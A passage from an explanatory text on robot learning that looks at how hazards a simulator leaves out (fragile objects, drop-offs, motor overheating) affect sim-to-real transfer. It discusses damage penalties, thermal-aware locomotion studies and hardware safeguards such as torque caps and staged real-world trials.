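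Real robots can face a similar risk. The better a policy copes with heavy loads and rough ground, the longer the robot can keep working under conditions that wear out its parts.

### A grip that is too strong

Protecting against one hazard can create another. Suppose the two-fingered gripper's 0.5 kg block breaks if either finger presses with more than 8 N, and the simulator leaves out this limit. The table gives the results for two real-world friction coefficients.

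| Friction range in training | Real coefficient 0.5 | Real coefficient 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 4.9 N, holds | 4.9 N, drops |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 8.2 N, breaks | 8.2 N, breaks |
| Within 0.02 of the measured value | 5.1 N, holds | 7.4 N, holds |

The policy trained without randomization crushes nothing but drops the more slippery block. The randomized policy never drops a block and breaks every one. Measuring the friction works in both cases, but only because the grip force happens to stay below the unknown breaking limit. A block with a measured friction coefficient of 0.3 would be gripped with about 8.8 N and break.

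If the engineer adds the breaking limit to the simulator and subtracts 1,000 points for a broken block, randomized training settles on a grip just below 8 N. That grip breaks no blocks and drops about one in 64, those with a friction coefficient below 0.306. If the engineer isn't sure of the limit and draws it uniformly between 7 and 9 N, the best grip falls to 7.0 N, which never breaks a block but drops one in eight. Randomization helps again here because it now varies the breaking limit.

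Balaji and colleagues built a general version of this penalty for household robots. They give every object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. At each step, the simulator subtracts mechanical damage

$$d=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\;0\big).$$

$F_{\parallel}$ is the total contact force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, as in a collision, and $F_{\perp}$ is the rest, as when two fingers squeeze a stationary egg. The weights α and β set how much each kind of force counts, $E$ is the load the object can bear without damage, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond that load. Similar rules cover heat and cold, and spilled liquid, though only one of the two simulators tracks temperatures and liquids. The damage score can be used to end an episode, reduce the reward or warn a person demonstrating a task. Balaji and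 colleagues report that using the score also made policies safer when transferred to a real robot.

The score is general in form, but someone still has to enter the values for an egg. It also relies on simulated contact forces, which are among a simulator's less reliable outputs. Lee's simpler advice for the same problem is to track task success, broken constraints and each part of the reward separately, because the total return can be high when the reward omits a way of failing.

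### Pushes that keep a walker from the edge

Randomization can also protect against a hazard by accident. Suppose a robot carries parcels along a loading dock with a one-meter drop beside it. The simulator has only rough ground beyond the edge, and the robot loses a few points for stepping onto it. The shortest way round a corner follows the edge.

A policy trained without pushes walks 2 cm from the edge, because nothing in training knocks it off course. If training includes random pushes that can shift the robot by 20 cm, the policy learns to keep about 20 cm away. When somebody on the real dock bumps the robot 10 cm sideways, the first policy falls off and the second doesn't. The second policy had no information about the drop. It kept its distance to avoid a small penalty that happened to be in the same place as the drop, much as SPiDR's car slowed down for reasons unrelated to tires.

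If the simulated floor continued past the edge with no penalty for crossing it, the pushes would not train the policy to keep away. They might even make a fall more likely, because a policy that has learned to recover from a shove with a few quick sideways steps could send the robot off the dock.

### Motors that overheat

The clearest recent evidence about unmodelled hazards concerns heat. A motor's main source of heat grows with the square of its torque, and the heat escapes slowly from a compact leg. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline policy for the Unitree Go2 robot dog on stairs, slopes and rough ground. They measured the robot's dynamics for the simulator and randomized its payload from 0 to 5 kg. The real robot then walked at 1 meter per second carrying 5 kg, the heaviest payload in the training range,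 and shut down after 19 minutes when one of its motors overheated.

The simulator varied the load but did not model motor temperature. Adding temperature would not have been enough, because training episodes last seconds and motors take tens of minutes to heat up. Ségas and colleagues estimate that 10 watts of extra heat warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. A penalty on the present temperature therefore hardly distinguishes a gait that will overheat the motors from one that won't.

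They penalized the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way. To predict it, they fitted a model of how heat flows between the twelve motors, the body and the air, using two recordings of more than four hours each. At the final temperatures, heat leaves as fast as the motors produce it, which gives a small system of linear equations that the computer can solve at every training step. The model's predictions on other runs, including some with a second Go2, were off by less than 1°C on average.

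The Go2 shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86°C, so the penalty concentrates on the hottest:

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12}x_i^{20}\right)^{1/20},$$

where $x_i$ is 0 for a predicted temperature of 40°C or less and 1 for 80°C. If one motor is heading for 80°C and the other eleven for 40°C, the penalty is 0.88, while a plain average would be 0.08. The policy never receives a temperature reading.

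| Test on the real Go2 | Baseline | Trained with the heat penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg payload, flat floor | overheated after 19 minutes (1.1 km) | battery empty after 174 minutes (10.0 km) |
| Power drawn with the payload | 244 W | 142 W |
| Factory circuit with stairs, no payload | overheated after 111 minutes (25 laps) | battery empty after 193 minutes (47 laps) |

The baseline walked in a crouch, while the new policy kept its legs straighter, which reduces the torque in the lower joints. Each figure comes from a single run, but the rooms were slightly warmer for the new policy, so room temperature did not help it. In simulation, adding a strong penalty on squared torque to the baseline provided part of the reduction in motor temperature. With a 5 kg payload, the hottest motor was on course to reach 131°C under the baseline, 80°C under the baseline with the penalty, and 72°C under the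 new policy. On stairs, the new policy followed speed commands less accurately, by about 0.02 to 0.03 meters per second.

Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) added a heat model to the simulator of an A1 robot in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*. Their policy received the motor temperatures, and its reward penalized heating near a 60°C limit. Training episodes lasted 20 seconds, too short to heat the motors, so they started the motors at random temperatures around the limit to give the policy practice with hot motors. They also randomized the air temperature from 0 to 35°C. In tests on the real robot with a 3 kg payload, a policy trained without the temperature reward walked for about 7 minutes before the front-left knee motor overheated. The new policy walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out.

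Randomizing temperature helped teach the policy about overheating once the simulator modeled temperature and the reward took it into account. However, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) warns that heavy temperature penalties make a policy conservative even when its motors are cool. The paper addresses this with a second network that adjusts the walking policy's commands based on motor temperature.

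### Protecting the robot by other means

OpenAI's robot hand broke often enough that the team treated reliability as a separate engineering problem. Akkaya and colleagues describe several measures to improve it, none of which involved training the policy to be gentler.

The team manually set each motor's maximum torque to the lowest value at which the robot hand could still reliably reach a series of commanded positions. This prevented breakage and kept performance consistent better than their automatic methods did. They also fitted a larger pulley at the wrist, which reduced the tendon tension needed for a given torque, and the wrist tendons lasted more than three times as long. Better tensioners made the finger tendons last about five to ten times as long. The team moved sensor cables inside the fingers to reduce wear and worked with the manufacturer to strengthen parts that kept failing.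 A monitoring system continuously recorded the hand's sensor readings and alerted people to faults such as a breaking tendon, so that nobody ran experiments on a damaged hand.

Unlike training, these measures protect the hand whatever the policy does, but they also changed the robot. The new pulley was one of the changes made before the old block-turning policy stopped working well, so a safeguard can widen the reality gap.

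Training on the real robot would not have solved the problem either. The Ant that Lupu and colleagues trained on hardware still wore holes in its feet, and its reward did not take their condition into account.

Limiting what the policy can command works on the same principle as OpenAI's torque limits. Lee suggests using a conventional controller that respects explicit constraints and letting the learned policy make only bounded corrections to the controller's commands. For the gripper, a cap of 7.5 N on each finger would protect the block from a policy that commands 8.2 N. The engineer has to know that the block is fragile, but not the exact force that breaks it.

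Trials on the real robot can reveal hazards that nobody listed, provided that they last long enough. The Go2 policy that overheated after 19 minutes would have passed a ten-minute test. On the shortcut with the hidden 1 per cent danger, a robot has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 trips without an accident, and it needs about 300 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the danger at least once. Those 300 trips would bring three accidents on average, which would lose 3,000 points at full stakes but only about 30 if the first trials use a slow, padded robot that loses 10 points in a collision. Raising the speed and the load in stages limits the losses from early mistakes, though a hazard that appears only at full speed will stay hidden until the last stage.

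Engineers also need to add the robot's safeguards to the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that real robots often have virtual walls, current limits and procedures for stopping when communication fails, while simulators almost never do, so a policy may respond badly when one of these safeguards activates. If the real fingers can press with at most 7.5 N, the simulated fingers should have the same cap. A policy trained with this cap on friction from 0.3 to 0.7 would grip at 7.5 N and drop about one block in 15, and the engineer would see this in simulation before using the real robot.
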